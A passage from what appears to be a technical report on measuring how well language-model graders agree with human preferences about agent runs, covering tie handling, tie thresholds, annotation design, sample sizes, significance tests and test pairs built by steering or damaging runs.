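For the ten pairs, tau-b is 4/√(7 × 8), or 0.53. It leaves out pairs that both sides tie, so it gives no direct credit for recognising that two runs are equally good. The formula above also can't convert tau-b into a percentage of pairs.

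The ranking of metrics depended on how ties were counted. In the English–German data, a metric that used GPT-4 to score translations ranked first of 18 under tau-b, fifteenth when ties counted as errors, and sixth under Deutsch and colleagues' own method, which treats ties as a third answer.

Tau-b also has a loophole when researchers calculate it for each item and then average. If a metric gives every translation of a sentence the same score, tau-b is undefined for that sentence, which in practice drops out of the average. In one comparison, one metric's average covered 773 sentences and another's covered 1,133. The first metric appeared to be ahead, 0.281 to 0.270, but on the 773 sentences included in both averages, the second was ahead, 0.296 to 0.281. Agent tests that average over tasks would have the same problem if they skipped tasks on which the grader tied every run.

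Preference agreement is a form of rank correlation, so when the two seem to disagree, the cause is which pairs were compared, how they were grouped or how ties were treated. Two values of tau may not be comparable. Song and colleagues report a tau of 0.55 and Zheng and colleagues report 0.57, but Song's tau measures whether larger score gaps go with more favourable human votes across the 400 pairs. Zheng's is the number of agreements minus disagreements, divided by the total number of comparisons.

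### Setting a threshold for ties

Treating a tie as a third answer unfairly penalizes graders with very fine scores. If a grader gives one run 0.731 and another 0.729, the difference almost certainly doesn't matter, but it prevents a tie. Deutsch and colleagues found that some metrics tied fewer than 1% of the English–German pairs, while others tied around 70%.

Tie calibration counts any gap between two scores that is smaller than a threshold as a tie. It tries each gap found in the data as the threshold and keeps the one that gives the highest agreement with the human preferences and ties. Each metric gets its own threshold, so metrics with fine-grained scores can be compared fairly with those that use only a few values.

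*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) instead picks the threshold that makes the grader tie about as often as people do. This uses less information from the human labels, because it depends only on how many pairs people tied, not on which ones.

Choosing a threshold on the test data inflates the result, whatever the method. Suppose that in the ten-pair example, the grader's scores differed by 0.3 on the one pair that only the people tied, and by at least 0.5 on every other pair the grader didn't tie. A threshold of 0.4 would make that pair a tie for the grader too, raising agreement from 0.60 to 0.70. Because the gain comes from a single pair, there is little reason to expect it on the next ten.

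Deutsch and colleagues tested a threshold chosen on the previous year's data. For one metric on English–German translation, agreement changed by only about 2% in relative terms. On Chinese–English the threshold did not carry over, probably because people had tied 23% of the pairs in one year and 41% in the other. They still defend choosing the threshold on the test data when the aim is to compare metrics, since every metric gets the same advantage. That is reasonable for a competition, but a developer who wants to predict how a grader will do on next month's runs needs to choose the threshold on one set of labelled pairs and measure agreement on another.

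Song and colleagues set their threshold on the same 400 pairs they used for the test. Kappa changed by less than 0.03 when they tried values from 0.03 to 0.08, so their choice probably didn't inflate the measured agreement much. This check can't show that the threshold would suit new data with a different share of ties.

A threshold for ties also means that runs can't be ranked directly from their ties. With a threshold of 0.5, a run scoring 6.4 ties with runs scoring 6.0 and 6.8, but the run scoring 6.8 beats the one scoring 6.0. This isn't a problem when comparing one pair at a time.

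### Reporting coverage

Coverage is the share of pairs on which the grader does not tie. Reporting it beside the accuracy on those pairs separates ties from wrong choices, which a single percentage can combine. *AD4EDU* (Psychias and Gao, 2026) reports both for a grader of audio descriptions, the spoken accounts of slides and diagrams that make lectures accessible to blind students. The study used 250 pairs in which one description broke a known rule, and added tie-breakers in stages.

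| How the grader decides | Coverage | Accuracy when decided | Correct, of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score only | 72% | 88.3% | 64% |
| Ties broken by the sum of six category scores | 88% | 89.1% | 78% |
| Remaining ties broken by similarity to a reference text | 99% | 85.4% | 85% |

The last column is coverage multiplied by accuracy, which is the same as counting ties as errors. It improves at every stage, so the full procedure is best on that measure. Judged on accuracy alone, it is better to stop after the first tie-breaker.

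The two columns together also show how accurate each tie-breaker was. The category scores settled about 40 more pairs and got roughly nine in ten of them right, so they contained information that the overall score had lost. The similarity measure settled nearly all the rest but got only a little over half of them right, hardly better than chance. Using it does no harm if one description must be chosen every time, but if undecided pairs can go to a person, it would be better to stop after the category scores.

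A study can let readers calculate agreement under whichever tie rule suits their use by publishing five counts: agreements, reversals, ties by the grader only, ties by people only, and ties by both.

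## How are human preferences collected, and how many are enough?

People can compare two runs directly or rate each one separately, and the two methods don't always lead to the same preference.

### Comparing runs or rating them

When runs are long, rating each one takes less work than comparing them in pairs. Someone rating eight runs reads eight logs, but comparing all 28 possible pairs means going back to the same logs many times. However, people use rating scales differently, as with the trip-planning scores mentioned earlier, so the same person should rate both runs of a pair.

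Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, collected both ratings and pairwise comparisons from the same experts, though they were judging Chinese paintings rather than the work of agents. Fifteen specialists, five for each of three kinds of painting, rated 150 paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition. Two days later they started comparing pairs of the same paintings. The researchers turned each expert's answers into a ranking and correlated it with the group's consensus. The Spearman correlations for individual experts ranged from 0.777 to 0.923 for comparisons and from 0.714 to 0.870 for ratings.

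They also converted the ratings into preferences on the same pairs the experts had compared. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of the pairs when they compared the paintings directly, but on only 28.7% when the preferences came from their ratings. This is probably partly because the experts used the scale differently. One expert's average rating was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, although everyone could look at example paintings for the score levels.

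The experts always did the comparisons after the ratings, and already knowing the paintings may have improved their comparisons. The comparisons also took 108 hours in total, against seven for the ratings. One expert's comparisons correlated at 0.860 with the whole panel's comparisons. Three experts' ratings correlated at 0.910 with the whole panel's ratings and took about a fifth of the time. The ratings have a slight advantage here because three experts are most of a panel of five, but it still isn't clear that comparisons, the better method per judgement, are also better per hour.

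It is unclear how far this carries over to agents. People can't take in two logs of a hundred steps each side by side, as they can two paintings, so comparison may lose some of its advantage and take even more effort. But someone who has read both runs can rate each one and then choose between them with little extra effort.

### What annotators see

In the booking example, a person who sees only the two reservations knows that one cost £185 and the other £230, but not that the agent in run A kept repeating its searches or that the agent in run B paid without asking. A grader that has read the full log will sometimes disagree with that person simply because it had more evidence.

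Raters can compare final results alone when only the finished work matters. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, gave experts the request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work to rank. Even without logs, each comparison took over an hour on average. Raters also need the log to judge how an agent behaved along the way.

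Annotators don't always use all the evidence they are given. In *ReFigBench*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild published scientific figures as editable PowerPoint slides. Annotators saw the original figure, images of two slides and a short list of each slide's editable objects. They were told to judge appearance and editability together but still tended to reward the better-looking slide, while the grader took points off slides whose arrows would no longer move with the boxes they joined.

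The grader can also have less evidence than the humans. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of professional work involving images and documents, gave the human experts each task's input files but gave the grader only the request, the finished work and the criteria. This difference was useful because high agreement with the experts would suggest that the criteria contained everything the grader needed.

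Annotators should not know which system produced which run, or how the grader judged it. The system's identity is hard to hide completely. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the filenames but did not edit the work itself, in which OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

The two runs should be shown in random order, so that a habit of choosing the first one doesn't always favour the same system. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) randomised the order and hid the grader's choices when they checked a grader of tutoring answers in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*. However, both annotators were co-authors, and outside annotators would have made the check more convincing.

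### How often graders and people agree

OpenAI's researchers also built an automated grader for GDPval, based on GPT-5, now an old model. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. The grader compared two pieces of work directly, so this result doesn't test preferences inferred from scoring each piece separately.

Each comparison was between a model's work and a human professional's. A verdict counts as 1 if it favours the model, 0 if it favours the professional and 0.5 if it is a tie. Agreement is the average of 1 − |H − A|, where H is the expert's verdict and A is the grader's. Matching verdicts score 1, opposite preferences score 0, and a pair scores 0.5 if one verdict is a tie and the other a preference. In the earlier ten-pair example, this gives (5 + 1 + 1.5)/10, or 0.75.

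Both figures were highest for the weakest models, whose work is easiest to tell from a professional's. The grader agreed less with experts about the work of OpenAI's stronger models, and the researchers connect this to the tendency of models to favour their own output. They left out 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not grade them reliably.

Singh and colleagues later used the same formula on pass/fail verdicts for single criteria. Their grader, based on GPT-6 Luna, agreed with experts 96.2% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 99.8% of the time. The criteria named exact values and required fields, so there was little to disagree about, whereas GDPval's experts had to weigh accuracy against things like style and layout. The 30-point rise in agreement since GDPval therefore doesn't mean that graders have improved by that much.

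ReFigBench is closer to the kind of test this report covers. A language model scored each slide separately on five criteria worth 100 points in total, and the slide with the higher total counted as its preference. People gave 4,270 verdicts, of which 2,990 favoured one slide. The model agreed with 72.4% of those preferences, and it agreed much more often when its two scores were far apart.

| Gap between the grader's scores | Human preferences | Agreement |
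|---|---|---|
| Under 2 points | 306 | 46.7% |
| 2 to under 5 | 610 | 58.2% |
| 5 to under 10 | 816 | 70.2% |
| 10 or more | 1,258 | 87.0% |

A developer could accept the grader's preference when the gap is at least ten points and send closer pairs to a person.

Annotators agreed with each other on only 59.1% of the 154 pairs that more than one of them judged. Fan and colleagues conclude that the grader agrees with people more often than people agree among themselves. The evidence for this is weak because the grader's 72.4% agreement leaves out all ties in the human judgments, and the paper doesn't specify whether the 59.1% does too. When the researchers kept ties as a third possible answer, the grader's agreement fell to between 51% and 53%.

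### Is human agreement a ceiling?

A grader can agree with people more than they agree with each other, although researchers often treat agreement between people as the upper limit, and Singh and colleagues call their 99.8% a ceiling. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) showed this with simulations. Two simulated annotators labelled items with some randomness, and a simple model learned from their labels. The model's kappa with the annotators averaged about 0.35, while their kappa with each other was 0.16, because the model had learned the pattern behind the labels without copying the random errors. The model could still do worse than the annotators if it lacked information they had used.

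The argument also works on paper. Assume that one run in each pair is truly better, that every person picks it with probability p, and that people make their mistakes independently. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement between people = p² + (1 − p)²

If two people agree 71% of the time, p, the chance that a person picks the better run, is about 0.82. A perfect grader always picks the better run, so it would agree with a person about 82% of the time. A grader can therefore agree with people more often than people agree with each other.

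If the grader picks the better run with probability g, its agreement with one person is

gp + (1 − g)(1 − p)

GDPval's 65.7% agreement then gives a g of about 0.74. By this estimate, the grader was wrong on roughly a quarter of the comparisons and was about eight points behind the experts in accuracy, compared with five points in agreement. The estimate is rough because the formula doesn't account for the ties that GDPval allows.

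Agreement with one person understates a grader's accuracy, g, whenever g is above one half and people make mistakes. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) formalizes this idea with a proof that agreement with combined human labels can give a lower bound on true accuracy.

Real pairs differ in difficulty, which lowers the 82% agreement expected between a perfect grader and a person. If half the pairs are so obvious that everyone gets them right, and the other half are so close that people guess, two people agree on 75% of the pairs. A perfect grader also agrees with each person on 75%, so human agreement is the ceiling in this case. If people agree 71% of the time and are at least as likely to be right as wrong on every pair, a perfect grader would agree with one of them between 71% and 82% of the time, depending on how the difficulty varies.

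Shared mistakes matter more. Suppose everyone wrongly prefers the output with more polished formatting on one pair in ten, and people err independently on the rest. If two people agree on 71% of all pairs, a perfect grader would agree with either of them on only about 72%. A grader that made the same formatting mistakes but was otherwise perfect would score higher. Asking more people doesn't help, because they would all make the same mistakes.

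### Comparing a grader with one person or several

A majority vote cancels some individual errors. If each person is right 82% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three people is right about 92% of the time. Without any change to the grader, GDPval's grader would then agree with the majority on about 70% of the comparisons, up from 66% with a single expert. That is close to the 71% agreement between two individual experts.

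*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a real example of this mistake. On one criterion, graders seemed to do better than people when the researchers compared the graders with the average of three people, but the people with each other individually. When both comparisons used individuals, the average correlation was 0.418 for the graders and 0.474 for the people.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by testing whether the grader can replace a person. It draws three people's labels for each item, replaces one with the grader's label and checks whether agreement within the group falls. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items, and the grader passes if disagreement rises by less than 10% in at least 95% of them. With a standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and about 100 items were often enough to decide.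 Passing means that the grader agrees with the group about as well as another person would, so a grader that shares the group's biases can pass.

### When people want different things

The ceiling calculation assumes that one run really is better. Suppose instead that 82% of travellers prefer a cheap flight with a long stop and 18% prefer a more expensive direct one. Two random travellers agree about 71% of the time, and a grader that always picks the cheap flight agrees with 82% of travellers. These are the same numbers as before, but here people disagree because their preferences differ, not because anyone made a mistake.

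In such a case, the grader that always sides with the majority scores highest, even though it goes against the minority every time. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proves this for accuracy. Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, objects more generally to treating differences between annotators as noise around a single correct answer.

Asking the same person about the same pair twice helps to separate mistakes from differences in values, because someone who is guessing is more likely to change their answer than someone who wants something different from the other raters. Zhao and colleagues gave each expert 30 repeated pairs, and the experts repeated their verdicts between 78% and 93% of the time. Some of the disagreement among the experts therefore probably came from inconsistency rather than differences in values.

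Majority votes hide this information, because a two-to-one vote produces the same label as a unanimous one. Asking a third person to settle disputes hides it too. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a benchmark of paired agent runs, two annotators independently chose the better run, and a senior annotator decided when they disagreed. The final label alone doesn't show whether the first two annotators disagreed.

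Researchers can avoid the loss by keeping the individual votes. If two of three people prefer run A, they can give a grader that prefers A two thirds of a point, its average agreement with the three people. Omar and colleagues suggest testing the grader within each group when groups are likely to want different things, because a grader can pass overall while agreeing poorly with a small group.

### Which pairs, and how many

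Easy pairs inflate agreement and near-ties lower it. On ReFigBench, the grader matched about 54% of the human preferences when the score gap was under five points and 87% when it was at least ten.

Agreement between people also depends on how close the pairs are in quality. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people comparing how well captions fitted images agreed 95% of the time, partly because many of the pairs differed greatly in quality. The annotators for *Aligning Agents via Planning* reached kappas of 0.71 to 0.86, but the researchers had already discarded every pair on which two rounds of automated judging disagreed, which probably removed many of the close ones.

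A random sample of the pairs the grader will be used on gives the most useful overall agreement figure. A developer who adds close pairs, perhaps to look for weaknesses, should report the results for those pairs separately.

For n independent pairs with agreement a, the 95% interval is roughly

a ± 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n)

With 200 pairs and 75% agreement, the margin of error is about ±6 points, so the true figure could plausibly be from 69% to 81%. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs. ReFigBench's human agreement figure is based on 154 pairs, so its margin is about ±8 points, which is another reason not to rely on it.

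The formula fails when pairs share a run. A grader might rank seven runs of a task correctly but place an eighth, the worst, above them all. Eight runs make 28 pairs, and the grader would get seven of them wrong by misjudging that one run, so its agreement would be 75%. The formula would give far too narrow an interval because the 28 pairs come from only eight independent runs.

Resampling whole tasks, as Landesberg did with prompts, deals with this. If a test has 20 tasks, the researcher draws 20 at random, allowing repeats, and calculates agreement on all the pairs from the tasks drawn. They repeat both steps several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Because pairs from one task stay together, the interval widens to reflect errors that affect several of them at once. With few tasks, even this interval is unreliable.

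The effect on sample size can be large. If each task supplies m pairs, and r is the correlation between the grader's successes on pairs from the same task, then n pairs are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. With ten pairs from each of 20 tasks and r = 0.2, the 200 pairs are worth only 71, and the margin grows from ±6 points to ±10.

ReFigBench shows the benefit of spreading pairs over many tasks. Its human preferences covered nearly a thousand figures, so each figure contributed only a few. When Fan and colleagues resampled by source figure, they got an interval of 70.7% to 74.1%, almost the same as if all 2,990 preferences had been independent. A developer who can collect 200 pairs should therefore take one or two from each of many tasks rather than 28 from each of seven.

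A confidence interval computed by resampling tasks treats the annotators as fixed. If the same three people judged everything, the interval doesn't show how much the result would change with three others.

Developers also have to choose between collecting judgements on more pairs and having more people judge each pair. Suppose a developer can pay for 600 judgements, each person picks the better run 82% of the time, and the grader does so 80% of the time. With one judgement on each of 600 pairs, the developer could estimate the grader's accuracy to within about 6 points. With three judgements on each of 200 pairs and a majority vote, the margin would be about 7 points. But the first plan works only if the developer knows how reliable people are, so a second person should judge some of the pairs. Several judgements per pair are also better for studying individual errors, because they make it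 clearer whether the grader or the person was wrong.

### Comparing two graders

When two graders judge the same pairs, checking whether their separate intervals overlap wastes information. Pairs that both get right, or both get wrong, tell the developer nothing about which is better. McNemar's test uses only the pairs on which exactly one grader is right. If grader X alone is right on b pairs and grader Y alone is right on c, the test calculates

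(b − c)² / (b + c)

If the graders are equally good, this exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

Suppose X gets 155 of 200 pairs right and Y gets 145, so X leads by five percentage points. If X alone is right on 25 pairs and Y alone on 15, the result is (25 − 15)²/(25 + 15) = 2.5, and the lead could easily be chance. If the same totals come from a split of 12 to 2, the result is (12 − 2)²/(12 + 2) ≈ 7.1, and X is probably better. With as few as 14 such pairs, an exact version of the test is safer. It gives the probability that 14 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 2, which is about 1.3%.

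McNemar's test also needs independent pairs. If each task supplies several pairs, the developer can resample whole tasks and calculate the difference between the two graders each time.

The same approach can compare a grader with a second person. Puech and colleagues tested a tutoring grader on 204 comparisons. It agreed with the two annotators on 74.0% and 73.0% of them, while the annotators agreed with each other on 69.6%. The grader's agreement was on average 3.9 percentage points higher, but the 95% interval from resampling ran from −2.5 to +10.0, so 204 comparisons were too few to show that the grader agreed with the annotators more often than they agreed with each other.

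## Can test pairs be built so that the better run is known in advance?

Human preferences are expensive to collect, and a developer who grades on several criteria needs them for each one. People who have decided which of two runs was friendlier must review both again to decide which was clearer, and their judgments may go out of date when the agent changes. A developer could use a stronger model to check the grader instead, but as Chang and colleagues point out, someone would then have to check the stronger model.

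An alternative to having people judge every pair is to produce two runs so that one should be better. The way the pair was made then determines the reference preference, and people only need to check a sample of pairs.

### Telling an agent to do better or worse

Chang and colleagues' method, PADMÉ, starts from a task and a criterion, such as rebooking a flight and friendliness. A language model writes three instructions for the agent, aimed at bad, adequate and good performance on that criterion. For friendliness, these might be to give cold, curt replies, to keep a neutral tone, and to be warm. PADMÉ picks two of the three levels and runs the agent on the task twice, adding one of the two instructions to its prompt each time. The agent's model and the simulated customer stay the same. PADMÉ then labels the run whose instruction aimed at the higher level of performance as the better one.

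Several rules keep the comparison fair. The instructions can't include the customer's details, because one run might then start with more information than the other. They also can't give the agent exact sentences to use or assume how the task should end. The bad instruction has to describe the opposite of the criterion. If the criterion is friendliness, for example, the agent should be dismissive and not merely brief.

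The agent may still fail to do what the instruction asks. Two small language models therefore compare the runs side by side, in random order and without the label. PADMÉ keeps the pair only if both choose the labelled run, and otherwise tries again, up to twice.

Chang and colleagues used 375 customer-service tasks from τ³-bench, a successor to τ-bench, covering airlines, banking, retail and telecoms. Their three criteria were friendliness, communication clarity, and task resolution, meaning whether the agent settled the customer's problem. The 1,125 combinations of task and criterion yielded 1,000 pairs, divided fairly evenly among the criteria. The set cost $23.63 to make, or about two cents per pair. Six people were paid $50 each to check a sample of 150 pairs, which comes to $2 per pair.

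### Do people agree with the labels?

The six annotators were engineers and researchers at Chang and colleagues' own company. They worked in two panels of three, and each panel judged 75 pairs. For each pair, the annotators saw both runs and had to choose the better one on the stated criterion.

The researchers drew the sample before filtering, so it shows the filter's effect on agreement. The human majority agreed with the label on 110 of the 150 pairs (73.3%) and on 88 of the 104 pairs that passed the filter (84.6%).

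Some of the remaining mismatches are probably human errors. Two annotators on the same panel agreed on only 67.6% of pairs on average. Under the simple model of human agreement used earlier, each person would be right about 80% of the time and a majority of three about 89%. Even perfect labels would then differ from the majority on about one pair in nine.

The filter also removed useful pairs, a drawback not reflected in the 84.6%. Of the 46 pairs it removed, 22 were ones where the human majority had agreed with the label. People noticed the intended difference in these pairs but a small language model failed to detect it, so they are some of the best pairs for exposing a weakness in a language-model grader. Chang and colleagues argue that filtering did not make the test trivial, because the annotators' average confidence barely changed, from 1.49 to 1.51 on a scale from 0 to 2. That suggests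 the remaining pairs are no easier for people, but they could still be easier for models.

### How well the graders did

Chang and colleagues write f(x; c) for the score, from 0 to 1, that grader f gives run x on criterion c. The grader agrees with the label when f(x⁺; c) > f(x⁻; c), where x⁺ is the run labelled better and x⁻ is the other, so a tie counts as a disagreement. Agreement between any other two sources of preferences, such as a human majority and the labels, is the share of pairs on which they make the same choice.

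The 25 models tested as graders agreed with the labels on 36.8% to 85.1% of the pairs, averaging 70.1%. The table below breaks this down, with the first column of figures covering only the 104 filtered pairs that people checked.

| Pairs | Human majority agreed with label | Average of 25 graders | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendliness | 39/42 (93%) | 80% | 96% |
| Task resolution | 28/36 (78%) | 68% | 85% |
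| Communication clarity | 21/26 (81%) | 62% | 73% |
| Bad against good | 33/36 (92%) | 74% | 88% |
| Bad against adequate | 29/38 (76%) | 73% | 85% |
| Adequate against good | 26/30 (87%) | 63% | 82% |

Results for each criterion can change which grader a developer should pick. GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano had almost the same overall accuracy (78.7% and 79.4%), but Sol was more accurate on friendliness (97% vs. 84%) and less accurate on clarity (64% vs. 74%). Nano is therefore the better choice for a developer who mainly wants clear explanations.

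Graders had the most trouble telling adequate runs from good ones, although people seem to have managed it. Graders were hardly better at telling bad runs from good ones than at telling bad runs from adequate ones. Chang and colleagues also found that graders that gave higher scores on average tended to be less accurate. They suggest that a lenient grader scores good and adequate runs close together near the top of the scale.

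A grader can match the labels often without agreeing as often with people. Claude Opus 5 and the human majority each matched the labels on about 85% of pairs. Claude's agreement with the majority could therefore range from about 70% of pairs, if their mismatches with the labels never overlapped, to about 95%, if they overlapped as much as possible. A grader that always sided with the majority would score only about 85% on this test, so a higher score wouldn't necessarily mean that a grader agreed more with people.

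### Damaging a good run

Another way to build a pair is to damage a copy of a good run. KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, calls this "gold-labelling by degradation" and lists nine ways to do it. Five alter a tool call by changing the value of an argument, removing a required argument, adding a nonsensical one, naming the wrong tool, or corrupting the result. The other four insert a call to an invented tool, delete an intermediate step, cut the run off halfway, or pad it with repeated steps.

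Padding makes the worse run longer, so a grader that rewards length will get the pair wrong. KC tried this only on written answers, where a small model comparing two answers side by side chose the padded one in 7.5% of English cases and 25% of Hindi cases. The damaged runs would work equally well for a grader that scores each run separately, since the label doesn't depend on how the runs are graded.

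The label is correct only if the edit makes the run worse. In the booking example, run A repeated some searches, and deleting a repeated search would improve the run.

Unlike a steered run, a damaged copy differs from the original at a known place. The originals are also useful because they can reveal a grader's false alarms, as Mohammadi (2026) shows in *trajectory-judge*. A script handled requests at a simulated customer-support desk without mistakes, and Mohammadi inserted a single fault into copies of its runs. The test set had 300 faulty runs and 100 correct ones. A small grader flagged 99% of the faulty runs, but it also flagged every correct run.

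Mohammadi therefore recommends paired discrimination, the share of faulty runs that a grader flags minus the share of their originals that it flags. If a flagged run scores 0, an unflagged run scores 1, and ties get half credit, paired discrimination equals 2A − 1, where A is preference agreement. The small grader's paired discrimination was about zero, which is equivalent to preference agreement of about 0.5, the level expected from guessing.

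The comparison also shows when a grader lacks the evidence it needs. Another of Mohammadi's graders saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. When a fault left the reply unchanged, this grader flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the originals just as often, because the text it read was the same.

Ghafouri (2026, *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*) found the same thing with agents that work on patient records, where the faults included wrong doses and skipped laboratory checks. Six graders that saw only the final answer could not tell faulty runs from correct ones when the answer was the same. When graders saw the full run, paired discrimination reached 0.75, equivalent to agreement of about 0.88.

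### Are built faults easier to spot?

Mohammadi also had a language model work at the same support desk, which allows a small comparison with natural failures. Thirteen of the model's 60 runs were faulty according to a rule-based check, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. A grader told to check each step flagged six of those 13, compared with 44 of the 50 early stops that Mohammadi built.

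In the seven natural failures that the grader missed, the agent looked up the order and then wrote a reply that sounded as if the problem was resolved. The built versions ended with a holding message, which is easier to recognise as unfinished. Thirteen runs are too few for a reliable rate, and the same model was both agent and grader. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a grader will catch natural faults as often as built ones of the same type.

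Edits can also leave clues. In 75 of Mohammadi's faulty runs, the agent refunded the wrong amount but its reply still stated the right one, because the edit did not change the reply. When the language model itself issued refunds, it always stated the amount it had refunded. A grader could therefore detect the inserted fault from the mismatch without knowing the correct amount.

Running the altered tool calls again, as Mohammadi did, prevents some of these contradictions. Otherwise the log might show a search for flights to Porto that returned fares to Lisbon.

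To check whether graders react to signs of editing, Ghafouri included 60 runs with harmless changes, such as reordered fields or an extra zero at the end of a decimal, alongside 416 faulty runs. A grader that scores runs separately should give the original and the harmless copy the same score. Pairs like these would also add ties to PADMÉ, whose labels never include one.

Deliberately added faults can be very hard to spot if the edits are small. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, had a language model alter only one step or passage in a research agent's work. Fourteen models then scored the original and the altered version separately. A model was correct if it gave the original a higher score. The best results were 45.7% correct for faults in reasoning, 54.5% for faults in tool use and 47.5% for faults in the final report. Ties counted as errors, so a figure below 50% doesn't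 mean that a grader did worse than guessing.

The task was difficult partly because a single fault had little effect on the score of a long run. When GPT-5.4 scored individual steps instead of whole runs, its accuracy on the reasoning faults rose from 37.1% to 55.7%.

The person who builds a test therefore largely determines how difficult it is, so a grader's score on a built test is weak evidence of how it will do on ordinary runs. The ranking of models may carry over better. *DataTrace* (2026), which tests agents that search for faults in data systems, compared three models on built faults and real incidents. The two stronger models scored 43% and 19% on the built faults and 70% and 45% on the real incidents, while the weakest scored about 10% on both. The ranking was the same on both, but with three models that would happen by chance one time in six.

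Repeating the same few faults also makes a test look more informative than it is. Mohammadi added an invented promise to the reply in 50 runs, using four different sentences. The step-checking grader caught one of them, an apology with a voucher, all eight times it appeared, but caught the other three only once in 42 appearances combined. Its 18% success rate on this type of fault mainly reflects how often the voucher sentence was used, and another 50 runs with the same sentences would add little information.

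### Does only the intended quality change?

An instruction to be clearer may also make an agent more successful, and a grader could then choose the right run without judging clarity. Chang and colleagues tested for this with τ³-bench's own success check, which doesn't use a language model. In the friendliness pairs, the two runs were about equally successful. In the 316 clarity pairs, the clearer run did better in 40, worse in 14 and equally well in the rest, so clarity and success overlap, but only slightly. The success check can't detect whether the friendlier runs were also longer or clearer.

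For task resolution, both runs got the same result from the success check on 271 of the 329 pairs, and on nine the run labelled worse did better. The criterion's definition may partly explain this, because it gives credit for refusing a forbidden request and explaining why. Some instructions probably also changed how the agent behaved without changing what it achieved, which would help explain why people agreed with only 78% of these labels.

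Damaging a copy of a run keeps the difference smaller, but one edit can still introduce several faults. In *Time to REFLECT*, two people checked every pair and confirmed that the altered version contained the intended fault, that the original did not, and that the edit had caused no other serious fault. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.86.

### Graders related to the models that made the pairs

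A grader may have an advantage on runs it produced or pairs it helped to select. Three of the 25 graders that Chang and colleagues tested had also served as the agent. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, scored 86.5% on pairs made from its own runs and 77.4% on the others. But the average across all the graders was also higher on those pairs, at 75% against about 68% for the rest, so the gap may not be favouritism. Another, Nemotron Lightning 3.5, scored much lower on pairs from its own runs (52.1%) than on the others (67.8%).

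The effect of selection is harder to measure. The two models, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron, had also served as the filter, so the final set contains only pairs on which they had already chosen the labelled run. As graders, gpt-oss-120b came seventh of 25, ahead of several much larger models, and Nemotron came twentieth, at 62.4%. Nemotron had told the runs in every pair apart when it compared them side by side, but often couldn't when it scored each run alone. The results don't show how either model would have done on pairs it hadn't approved.

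*Aligning Agents via Planning* avoids some of these problems by drawing about 70% of its material from ordinary attempts by several models. The rest had been edited. A panel of language models scored each run from 1 to 5, and the researchers paired high-scoring runs with lower-scoring ones. After the automated filtering mentioned earlier, 1,171 pairs remained, covering planning, recovery from errors, refusal of unsafe requests, and cases where the available tools don't help.

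No model both produced runs and sat on the panel, but the separation was incomplete because GPT-5 made some of the edits and its close relative GPT-5.1 was on the panel. GPT-5 was also tested as a grader. It had the best result on refusals, at 84.8%, but only 45.8% on the hardest planning pairs, so being related to the panel didn't help everywhere. Qwen-Plus, which compared the runs side by side, had the best average across the benchmark, at 70.0%. The best average among graders that scored each run separately was 69.2%.

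Natural runs make the test more realistic, but their labels are the panel's opinion. If the panel overlooks some kind of mistake, a grader that also overlooks it will score higher than one that notices it. Labels from steering or damage don't start from a model's opinion, although PADMÉ's filter adds one.

### What the human checks leave open

The kappas of 0.71 to 0.86 mentioned earlier for *Aligning Agents via Planning* measure agreement between the two people who judged 291 of its pairs, not between people and the panel. They show that one run in each pair usually looked better to people, which makes the pairs suitable for a test, but they don't show how often the panel had picked that run. The 84.6% in PADMÉ is more useful here because it compares human choices with the labels directly.

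Neither check shows that a grader that does well on built pairs will also agree with people about ordinary runs. An agent told to be confusing may fail differently from one trying to be clear. To find out, researchers would need to test the same graders on built pairs and on pairs of ordinary runs with human preferences, then compare how the graders rank on each. Without that evidence, a developer can still use built pairs to find the criteria on which a grader fails, but needs human judgements of ordinary runs to estimate how often the grader agrees with people.

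## Do preference agreement and correlation favour the same grader?

Preference agreement and correlation often favour the same grader, but they rank some graders in a different order. Most of these disagreements come from how researchers combine runs of different tasks, or from whether the measure takes the size of a difference into account.

### Pearson and Spearman correlation

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Write h for the human score of a run, g for the grader's score, and h̄ and ḡ for their averages over all the runs. Then

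r = Σ(h − h̄)(g − ḡ) / √(Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(g − ḡ)²)

where Σ means adding up over the runs. A run raises the top line if the person and the grader both put it above their own average, or both below, and lowers it if they put it on opposite sides. The bottom line keeps the result between −1 and 1. A grader that always gives half the human score, or always two points less, gets a perfect 1.

Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks. The lowest-scoring run gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and so on, with tied runs sharing their average rank. The size of the gaps between scores doesn't affect the result.

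Suppose a person and a grader score five runs of one task:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 7.0 | 7.1 | 7.2 | 7.3 | 2.0 |
| Grader | 7.3 | 7.2 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 2.0 |

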